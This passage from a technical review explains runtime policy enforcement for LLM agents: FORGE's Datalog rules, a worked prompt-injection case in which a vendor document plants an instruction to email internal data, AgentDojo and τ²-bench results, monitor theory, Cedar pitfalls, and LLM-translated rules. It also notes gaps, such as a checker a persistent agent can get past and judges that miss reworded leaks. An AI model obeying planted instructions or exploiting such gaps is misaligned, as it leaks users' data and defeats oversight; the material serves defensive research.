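Administrators write the rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In a Datalog rule, the statement to the left of `:-` holds if everything to the right of it holds. With the variable names slightly changed, the rule against sending secrets to outsiders is:

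```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line labels any event that brings in untrusted content as tainted. The second passes the label on to every event that depends on a tainted one, however many steps later. The next two lines do the same for secrets. The last line denies an action if it sends something to an outsider and carries both labels.

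In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | No | No |
| v2 | The agent requests the document | No | No |
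| v3 | The file system returns it, planted instruction included | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent requests a sensitive internal file | Yes | No |
| v5 | The file system returns the file | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes | Yes |

FORGE starts with recorded facts: v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive input, v6 is an external send, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The second line of the rule marks v6 as tainted because it depends on v3. The fourth line labels v6 secret because it depends on v5. All three conditions in the last line then hold, so FORGE blocks the email.

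If the agent had never opened the internal file, v6 would lack the secret label and the email would go out. An email to a colleague would also go out, because it is not an external send. The rule does not examine the email's text, so it would also block a harmless summary if the agent tried to send it to an outsider after reading both files. This caution has a drawback that shows up in the test results.

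For each proposed action, FORGE goes through the following steps:

1. It holds the action and identifies the message in which the agent proposed it.
2. It waits until the rule engine has received every event in that message's provenance.
3. It gathers the facts: the tool and its arguments, the verified identity and roles of whoever the agent is acting for, and the relevant part of the graph.
4. The engine derives everything that follows from the rules and the facts.
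5. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. If a permission follows and no denial does, it releases the action. If neither follows, it applies a default that the administrator has chosen.

FORGE uses a kind of Datalog that always finishes and gives exactly one result on a finite set of facts. The researchers can therefore guarantee that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided two conditions hold.

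FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to call tools, and it intercepts web requests that an agent's code makes through two common software libraries. It does not intercept raw network connections that the code opens, so it does not provide complete mediation.

The other is faithful observation, which requires the recorded events, dependencies and identities to be accurate. Datalog treats any unrecorded fact as false, so a missing fact can cause either kind of error. If nobody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted, the leaked email goes out. If a manager's approval is missing from the record, a rule that requires approval blocks a legitimate action. Facts can also be missing when a single function starts several tasks at once, because FORGE may check an action before it has recorded all the events that led to it.

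The guarantee does not cover the rules themselves, which may not express what their writers meant. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". FORGE's airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but they accept a confirmation from any point in the conversation and for any booking. In the constructed case, the customer's "yes" to the cheaper return flight would also satisfy that rule for a change to a different reservation.

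### Where enforcement helped and where it cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on two benchmarks that measure quite different things.

In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and the agent has tools that read and change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer any required information, so it can miss policy violations. In 17 of 1,368 retail conversations without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those 17 conversations still earned full marks.

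The researchers ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with each of the three models, with and without FORGE. The agents had the written policy in their prompts in both conditions. Across the three models, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. The retail gain could be chance, since the success rate changed by 0.7 points even in the retail tasks where FORGE blocked nothing.

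The airline gain varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model (out of 150) in which FORGE blocked something. The success rate in those combinations rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it was 84.8% with and without FORGE.

With 32 agents running at once, the median verdict took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Tasks took less than 7% longer on average.

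AgentDojo tests whether an agent resists planted instructions. The agent does ordinary jobs in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) settings. In the attacked runs, its tools return text meant to divert it to an attacker's goal. Each of five rounds had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every configuration in the table also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With no defences, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time.

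| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE with the provenance rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The 0.9% is 43 attacked runs, and it overstates the harm. In 33 of those runs, FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted, but the benchmark still counted the attempt as a successful attack. In the other ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, which FORGE couldn't block because it checks actions and not the final text.

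Enforcement helped on τ²-bench because the rules and the correct solutions come from the same policy document, so a forbidden action is nearly always a mistake. Of the blocked airline calls, 42 were cancellations of ineligible bookings and 22 added bags that nobody had requested. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that, without a check on a benchmark of this type, the wrong change goes through with no error message and the agent can no longer complete the task. A block leaves the booking intact and gives the agent another chance. In the airline tasks, agents succeeded in 52 of the 68 conversations in which FORGE had blocked a call.

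The AgentDojo rules depend on where an action's destination or target came from, which is only a rough guide to whether the action is harmful. Many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. If a user asks the agent to email a new colleague whose address is on a shared web page, the rules refuse the address because an outsider could have edited the page, and the agent has no other permitted way to finish the task. Agents completed the task in only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs that included a refusal. Part of the difference from τ²-bench may also be due to GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models in the airline tests and probably worse at recovering from a refusal.

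On the same engine, the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks with the provenance rules as with the FIDES rules, which come from an earlier system. The FIDES rules refuse any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The provenance rules examine each argument separately, so the agent can still write to an address that the user supplied, even after reading a suspicious document.

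Finer rules are harder to get right. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request contains no file name for the rule to match. The researchers' rule therefore finds the largest file in the directory listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. But if the agent lists the directory again after the deletion, the next file becomes the largest, and the rule would allow the agent to delete that too. The researchers had to add a second rule that refuses the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different largest file.

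With the tool filter, a language model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use, and software enforces the choice. The filter let through more attacks than FORGE but reduced ordinary task completion by about ten points instead of 21. That may be the better tradeoff for an agent that summarises public web pages, though a bank would probably choose differently.

### Combining rules and judgement

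Many policies contain both precise and vague parts. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline in microseconds by comparing two timestamps, while an LLM judge would take seconds and use tokens. Deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires interpretation. Someone has to send each part to the right kind of check. If each choice is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the parts of a ten-part rule will go to the right check only about 60% of the time.

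*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker that uses code to check dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records, and a decision model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The decision model returns probabilities instead of text, and the checker treats an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. The checker returns a flagged call to the agent at most twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This prevents endless loops but allows a persistent agent to get past the checker, so the design gives the agent stronger guidance but doesn't guarantee that it follows the policy.

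Other systems apply the rules first and use a model judge only for doubtful cases. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, routine commands from the Gemini assistant pass through a fast set of rules, and the judge compares ambiguous or riskier ones with the user's original request. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a similar checker for coding agents. Fixed rules can miss a dangerous command that has been disguised, for instance by storing the name of the delete command in a variable, so the system first rewrites commands into plainer forms. It consults the judge when the rules produce only a warning or a request for review, and adopts the stricter of the two verdicts.

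Under that arrangement the judge can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so it should catch more dangers but also raise more false alarms. It can improve little on Yang's own benchmark of 300 scenarios, because the production rules already gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time.

A deterministic rule can also rely on a judge for one fact. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE this way with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people and could pass private details from one to another. In their example, a manager asks whether Alex is free this week. The assistant's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress over a failed client pitch. A rule forbids replies that give reasons for Alex's absence, and a language model decides whether the draft does. FORGE blocks the draft, and the second attempt lists only the times when Alex is busy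 or free.

FORGE applies the verdict reliably, but the verdict depends on the model reading the draft correctly. If the model misses a cleverly worded mention of the doctor, the manager will see it. Palumbo and colleagues have not measured how often this would happen under deliberate attack. For a second rule, on sharing unreleased project results with a client, they avoided the problem by requiring a recorded approval from a vice-president, which the assistant cannot obtain by rewording its reply.

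## Which constraints can be enforced one action at a time

The rule requiring a vice-president's approval is easy to enforce because it depends on the past. When the assistant tries to share the project results, the approval is either on record or missing. Other constraints depend on future events, such as whether a refund is paid within seven days, or on what the agent would have done in different circumstances. A checker that receives one proposed action at a time lacks the facts to check either kind.

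### Safety and liveness

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are both mechanisms of this kind.

Schneider represents a run of the program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, written σ. A policy P is a test on S, the set of all runs the program can produce. The argument rests on three limits of such a monitor:

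1. It observes only the current run. The policy must therefore reduce to a test P̂ that each run passes or fails on its own: P(S) ⇔ P̂(σ) for every σ in S.
2. It cannot rely on later steps to repair a bad beginning, because the program might stop at any moment. If a finite run τ fails the test, every run that begins with τ must fail too: ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ) for every σ.
3. It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i.

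A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that a bad thing never happens. If G is the set of acceptable runs and τ is any continuation, the definition is:

σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

If a constraint can be enforced one action at a time, every run that violates it reaches a point after which no action can make the run acceptable. The airline's rule against cancelling flown flights meets this condition, because once the agent has cancelled a flown booking, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

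A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define it as a property that any finite run can still satisfy if it continues in the right way:

∀ finite σ ∃τ: τ begins with σ and P̂(τ)

"The agent eventually pays every refund it promises" is a liveness property. Even after a month without payment, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so there is never a step at which the monitor should intervene. Stopping the agent would guarantee that the refund never arrives. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still halt and deliver nothing.

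Most checkers for language-model agents refuse one action and let the agent continue. Schneider argued that a checker with this option can enforce no more policies than one that can only shut the agent down. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar result for gates that check tool calls before they run. Given correct facts, a gate can enforce exactly the safety policies whose acceptable histories its memory can recognise. A gate that can also replace a forbidden call with an allowed one enforces no additional policies, although it may let more useful work through.

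A monitor can sometimes secure a policy outside this class by enforcing a stricter one that is a safety property. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a policy that allows no runs at all. The usefulness of this approach therefore depends largely on how many legitimate actions the stricter policy would block.

### An automaton for the flown-flight rule

Schneider's notation for safety policies is the security automaton, a set of states joined by permitted steps. The monitor keeps track of the current state and blocks any step that has no arrow leading out of it. The rule "cancel only after a flown-status check on the same booking returned clear" needs two states for each booking B:

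```
Start in UNCHECKED

UNCHECKED -- check(B) returns clear ---------> CLEAR
UNCHECKED -- anything else except cancel(B) --> UNCHECKED
CLEAR ------ check(B) returns flown ---------> UNCHECKED
CLEAR ------ anything else ------------------> CLEAR
```

UNCHECKED has no arrow for cancel(B), so the monitor blocks that step. Suppose a customer has two bookings, an unused one (K7) and one they have already flown on (M2).

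| Run | Step | State of K7 after the step | State of M2 after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | check(K7) returns clear | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Allow |
| Compliant | Ask the customer to confirm | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Allow |
| Compliant | cancel(K7) | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Allow |
| Violating | check(K7) returns clear | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Allow |
| Violating | check(M2) returns flown | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Allow |
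| Violating | cancel(M2) | CLEAR | UNCHECKED | Block |

Without the words "on the same booking", a single automaton would serve both bookings. If the agent had checked M2 first and K7 second, the clear result for K7 would have let it cancel M2.

The automaton has a gap. If the check returns clear on Monday and the customer flies on Tuesday, the agent can still cancel on Wednesday. The airline can close the gap by adding an arrow from CLEAR back to UNCHECKED that the monitor follows when a flight on the booking departs. The monitor can respond to a departure even though it cannot prevent one.

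### Events a monitor cannot stop

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only record. The paper's first example is a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. The departure arrow is enforceable too, because the flight is observable and the cancellation is controllable.

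In their second example, a system must deliver something within three time units of a request. This is a safety property, because no later delivery can repair a missed deadline. But a clock tick completes the violation, and the monitor cannot prevent clock ticks. Schneider had already noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason. Basin and colleagues gave the exact conditions. A monitor can enforce a policy if and only if every violation happens at a controllable event, a program can recognise acceptable histories, and a run with no events is acceptable.

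A monitor can't detect a violation of the airline's promise to pay refunds "eventually", because no particular moment counts as a violation. If the airline instead promises to pay within seven business days, the monitor can raise an alarm when the seventh day ends without payment, though it still can't force the airline to pay.

The same limit explains why KAoS could only monitor obligations, such as the five-minute status report, after the fact. The violation occurs when five minutes pass without a report, so there is no action for a guard to block.

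Schneider points out that a deadline counted in steps is enforceable, because a monitor can refuse further steps. The airline could allow its agent three more tool calls after a customer accepts a cheaper flight, and then block everything except the refund request. An agent that stopped making calls would still comply with this rule, even if it never requested the customer's refund.

Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a policy written as a finite-state automaton is enforceable and, if it is, construct the monitor, though the computation may become impractical for large policies. Automatic analysis is not always possible for richer rule languages. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a rule will ever block anything. A program can determine this if the counters only increase and each rule compares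 a counter with a fixed limit.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

The enablers in the revised KAoS could send a status report on the agent's behalf, which a monitor that can only stop actions cannot do. Ligatti and colleagues study monitors with this power, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton can insert actions the program did not request, and can also suppress actions and release them later.

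Suppose the airline requires the agent to eventually send the customer a confirmation after every payment. An edit automaton could intercept the payment, report success to the agent, and hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation. It would then release both in the original order. Databases handle transactions similarly, recording intended changes and applying them only when the transaction is complete.

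This method enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable:

P̂(σ) ⇔ {σ′ : σ′ is a finite beginning of σ and P̂(σ′)} is infinite

Each time the sequence of actions becomes acceptable, the monitor releases all the actions it has been holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit".

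The monitor still cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and continues in this way forever. It closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it is holding.

Even where an edit automaton works, it may satisfy a duty by preventing the event that creates it. If the airline's agent never sends the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment. The rule holds because there is no payment to confirm, but the customer never receives the money.

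The method also requires actions that the monitor can convincingly pretend to have carried out. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the reply, and then decide whether it should have been sent, because there will be no reply. Delaying some actions changes their effect, and the monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key. For a monitor to pay overdue refunds itself on the sixth day, the airline would have to give it payment credentials and a reliable record of what each customer is owed.

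Ray's gates must immediately allow or block actions that cannot be undone. Such a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation.

A coding agent leaves more room for delay because it mostly changes files. *Tether* runs each command in its isolated layer and applies the changes to the real files only if the policy permits everything the command did. This doesn't work for network requests. The monitor holds each request while it checks what the command has done so far, but it can't recall the request after forwarding it.

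### Rules that depend on the path

FORGE's rule against leaks depends on what the agent has already read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives a general form for rules of this kind, in which a policy is a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A policy function takes the agent A, the path P it has taken so far, the action s* it proposes, and a record Σ shared by all the organisation's agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it treats an email to an outsider the same way whatever the agent has read.

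For most rules, the checker can update a few values after every step instead of rereading the whole path. Examples are the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. These values correspond to the state of a security automaton.

The framework combines the rules' scores into the probability that an action breaks at least one rule: v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ). If ten rules each return 5%, the combined score is about 40%, so a checker with a 30% threshold would block an action that no single rule scores above 5%. The formula assumes that the scores are real probabilities and that the rules' errors are independent. Kyvvu, a company that has built a version of the framework, treats the scores as measures of severity because it lacks the data to calibrate them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

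Tether's developers illustrate path dependence with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report.

Labels of this kind are an approximation, because information flow depends on more than one run. Suppose a confidential record shows whether the airline suspects a customer of fraud, and the agent replies to a refund request with either "approved" or "under review". There are four possible runs:

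| Run | Fraud flag | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | Set | Under review |
| b | Set | Approved |
| c | Not set | Under review |
| d | Not set | Approved |

If the system can produce all four runs, either reply is possible whatever the flag's value, so a customer cannot deduce the flag from the reply. If it can produce only runs a and d, the reply reveals the flag.

A monitor that judged each run separately would have to accept a, b, c and d, because together they form a system that keeps the secret. It would then also accept a system that produces only a and d, even though that system leaks the secret. So no test on single runs can capture the policy exactly. This argument is Schneider's, and it means the policy fails the first of the three conditions.

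A monitor can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example automaton forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, which would also stop an agent from sending a reply that is the same for every customer. Tether blocks less because it labels individual files, but it is still conservative when it cannot determine the source of data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as derived from the first, even if the script copied nothing.

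On two sets of recorded coding sessions, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs and stopped every attack. These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether could trace, and leave out work inside databases and background programs, as well as attacks that are harmful only because of what the content means.

### Constraints that need foresight

Bradshaw's group contrasted reactive policy mechanisms with deliberative planning. The contrast holds for rules that depend on earlier actions, because the checker can keep a label or a running total and do only a small calculation when the agent proposes an action. Some constraints, however, concern the combined result of several actions, or an action still to come. Administrators can often replace these with rules that check one action at a time, but the replacements may block legitimate work.

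| Constraint | Step-by-step version | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No customer receives more than $500 a day in refunds | Keep a running total and block any refund that would exceed the limit | None |
| The fraud flag does not influence replies | Block any reply that may depend on the flag | Replies that would have been the same either way |
| The agent eventually follows every payment with a confirmation | Require the confirmation first | Payments the agent would have confirmed afterwards |
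| Refunds arrive within seven business days | Block the agent's other changes until it requests the refund | Unrelated changes, and the refund may still be late |
| A flight change never leaves the customer without a seat | Book the new flight before cancelling the old one | Changes that need money or a seat from the old booking |

**Total harm** is easy to limit if the airline can count it. Ray describes a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks a transfer only if it would push that day's total over the cap. The gate needs a trustworthy clock to detect when a new day starts, but it doesn't need to predict later actions.

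The administrator still has to choose the right total. An agent that sends $500 to each of 100 people complies with a $500 cap per person while spending $50,000. A daily cap on all refunds would prevent that, but the gate would apply it to refunds in the order they arrive. If goodwill refunds use up the allowance early, the gate will block a refund that the airline legally owes later that day, whereas a planner could have reserved money for it. Other harms are hard to count. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* cites research on agents whose behaviour shifts gradually, with each step inside its limit, and leaves open how a checker that scores single steps would detect this.

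**Composite actions** can do harm when they are left half finished. To change a flight, the agent cancels the old booking and then books a new one. If the checker allows the cancellation but blocks the new booking because the fare is too high, the block leaves the customer without a flight. The best remedy is usually a single "change flight" operation in the booking system that completes both parts or neither. Otherwise the airline has to require the new booking first or check the agent's whole plan before it starts.

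**Future duties** are the hardest to handle, although a checker can look ahead to a limited extent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which lets developers write rules such as "before this call, the agent must have made that one" and "after this call, the agent must make that one". When the model proposes a call, a logic solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to generate another call.

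Suppose the airline requires a written notice after every cancellation and forbids messages to customers who have opted out. A checker that looked only at past actions would let the agent cancel an opted-out customer's booking. AGENT-C would block the cancellation because the agent could not then send the notice without breaking the other rule.

The solver shows only that a compliant continuation exists, and the agent may not follow it. If the model ends the conversation before completing a required action, AGENT-C records that the run ended in error, but the action is still not done. The rules also cannot refer to the results of future calls, so a developer can require the agent to call the refund tool but cannot require the refund to succeed.

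Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion within policy from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results mainly support enforcing rules that depend on facts available before the call, as in the paper's worked examples of checking a customer's identity before showing an order and sending refunds to an approved payment method.

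A checker without foresight also cannot predict how an agent will respond to a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a refusal, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. Recordings of unblocked runs look the same for both, so a developer who tests a checker only on such recordings may misjudge both its safety and how much it interferes with the agent's work.

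To measure the effect, Ray ran a small open model through 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks with two gates, each using a small language model as its judge.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict gate blocks so much partly because the judge makes mistakes and partly because the task is difficult, so a deterministic rule with good facts could block much less. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks run with and without a gate, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. The light gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes these additional successful attacks to gate refusals, which changed what the agent did next.

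## Writing rules for several stakeholders

Deterministic rules avoid the mistakes that Ray's model judge made, but whoever writes them still has to interpret the stakeholder's wishes, and any mistake then affects every later action. When several stakeholders write rules, those rules can also contradict each other even if each one is correct.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the payment company tells the airline, "Refunds go back to the card the customer paid with." Whoever turns this sentence into a rule has to name the action, choose conditions the checker can observe, set a default for cases no rule covers, and decide how to treat a missing fact.

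The airline's agent may have no tool called "refund". It can return money to a customer by cancelling a booking or moving it to a cheaper flight, and it can also send a travel certificate as compensation. The payment company cares about the first two actions, which use its network, but probably not about the certificate. In KAoS, a policy author picks a class of actions and narrows it by restricting properties such as who performs the action and where it sends something. The policy editor offers only values that fit each property, so the author cannot name a destination that the system does not recognise.

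"The card the customer paid with" then has to become a comparison between the card recorded in the request and the card recorded on the booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns policy documents into checks on tool calls. The checker accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by saying it has verified the card.

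No set of rules covers every case, so systems need a default. KAoS gives each domain a default that either permits or forbids any action the rules don't cover. If an agent belongs to two domains with opposite defaults, its guard uses the default of the domain with the higher priority. Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules from Amazon Web Services, always refuses a request that no rule permits. FORGE lets the organisation that installs it choose the default.

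Refusing by default takes more work at the start, because the airline has to write a permission even for looking up a flight. But staff will notice a forgotten permission quickly, since the agent can't do its job without it. If the default is to allow, they may not notice a forgotten prohibition until the agent has done something harmful.

The checker may also be missing a fact. KAoS then errs towards refusal by treating the action as matching any prohibition that depends on the missing value, and as not matching any permission that does. Uszok and colleagues reasoned that it should do this because it cannot rule out that the action is dangerous.

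Cedar handles this differently. If evaluating a rule produces an error, for instance because a record lacks the field that the rule refers to, Cedar skips that rule and decides from the others. Suppose the airline writes a general permission and a prohibition:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.card != resource.originalCard };
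```

If the booking has no original card on record, Cedar skips the prohibition, the general permission still applies, and the refund can go to any card. The airline can avoid this by putting the condition in the permission:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.card == resource.originalCard };
```

Now if the card is missing, Cedar skips the permission and refuses the refund by default. But any other permission that covers refunds would let them go to a new card, because Cedar allows a request if it satisfies one permission and no prohibition applies.

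Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, and its security guide warns rule authors about this. Its designers considered refusing every request whenever any rule produced an error, but rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 rules might refuse everything after somebody added a faulty 101st. Cedar reports the errors with its decision, so the airline's enforcement point could refuse a refund whenever a rule about refunds had failed.

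Even an error-free rule may not account for missing information. On its own, FORGE's provenance rule for destinations would allow an action with an empty destination field, because there is no destination to check. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a second rule that blocks the action when the field is blank.

A checker can also report uncertainty as a separate verdict. Craven's *Policies, Norms and Actions* describes a system for combining policies that distinguishes "no rule applies" from "a rule might apply, but a fact is unavailable". With this distinction, if the payment database were down, the airline's agent could ask the customer to wait instead of telling them they were not entitled to a refund.

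### Translation by language model

The airline and retail policies in τ²-bench each contain many such sentences, and Palumbo and colleagues needed several dozen formal rules for each policy. Developers increasingly ask a language model to write the rules. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models usually produce machine-readable rules, but these often mean something different from the original text.

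*RAISE* (2026) gives an example in Cedar about managers who issue payments. The requirement contains an exception for the corporate network, which is natural to write as a separate permission. Cedar accepts the resulting policy as valid, but the policy lets managers on the corporate network issue payments outside business hours, which the requirement forbids. The policy author meant the exception to relax one condition, but a separate permission bypasses the others too.

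Palumbo and colleagues check translations for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the text is represented by at least one formal rule, so a translation that omits the payment company's sentence fails this check. Faithfulness means that the text justifies every rule, so a translation that adds a $200 limit nobody asked for fails.

To check coverage, their translation system splits the policy into numbered requirements and makes every rule cite the one it came from. It then looks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements. To check faithfulness, a language model describes each rule in plain English without access to the original text, and the system compares that description with the requirement. If the model could read the original, it might describe the intended meaning of an ambiguous rule and hide the ambiguity.

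The researchers also compared the rules' verdicts with those of a model judge on recorded conversations, and revised the rules until the verdicts agreed or the judge was found to be wrong. They did this five times for the airline policy, using recordings from ten tasks, and tested each translation on three other tasks with five attempts each. Agents completed all 15 attempts under the hand-written policy, and 14, 15, 15, 13 and 10 under the five translations.

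In seven of the eight failures, all from a single task, the rules wrongly blocked a cancellation. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer flies business class, booked within the past 24 hours, had a flight the airline cancelled, or has insurance that covers the reason. The main error was that the rules required a covered reason for every cancellation, even those that qualified in another way.

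The comparison with the judge didn't reveal this error because the recordings included only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdict each time. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so both could misread a sentence in the same way and produce the same wrong answer.

Ideally, the text and the rules would give the same verdict in every state the system could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes this standard but notes that nobody can check it directly, because the text is ambiguous. When Yu and colleagues tested an agent without a checker on the τ²-bench airline tasks, 66.3% of its database changes broke the policy. The figure falls to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, which the policy leaves unclear. The agent's actions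 are the same under both readings, so only the airline can decide which figure is right.

Simple programs can catch other errors. In the translations that Yu and colleagues examined, a requirement to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

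The compiler checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and the arguments they accept, without using a language model. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13.2% for retail. This step was still necessary with a larger model, because six of the 91 rules that model proposed referred to an argument the tool does not accept.

With the finished rules, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over conversations in which an agent without a checker had succeeded. In a development domain, one rule blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in those conversations, while the same condition on another tool blocked none. Such a replay would have exposed the faulty cancellation rule only if the recordings had included a legitimate cancellation.

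Counting blocked actions does not show whether the rules are right. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for only 23 of the rules. A program checked the translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model checked its meaning. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the rules.

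The rules blocked all 89 runs on ordinary tasks in which an agent with the benchmark's standard tools tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the rules are too strict. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Because the test used recorded runs, it could not determine whether the agent would have met these requirements if the checker had refused its first attempt. It also did not measure whether agents could still finish their work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn protection off altogether if it gets in the way too often.

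The text that rules are translated from also affects whose interests they protect. Progent, another system for restricting tool calls, can have a language model write rules from each user's request. Yu and colleagues compared it with their own rules, which came from a bank's policy document, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time against Progent and never against the bank's rules. Most of Progent's failures involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name an account, so the rules could not tie the payment to the right recipient. The bank's rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before, however the user worded the request. But they also blocked a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill that the user had asked the agent to pay.

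### Four hand-written gates

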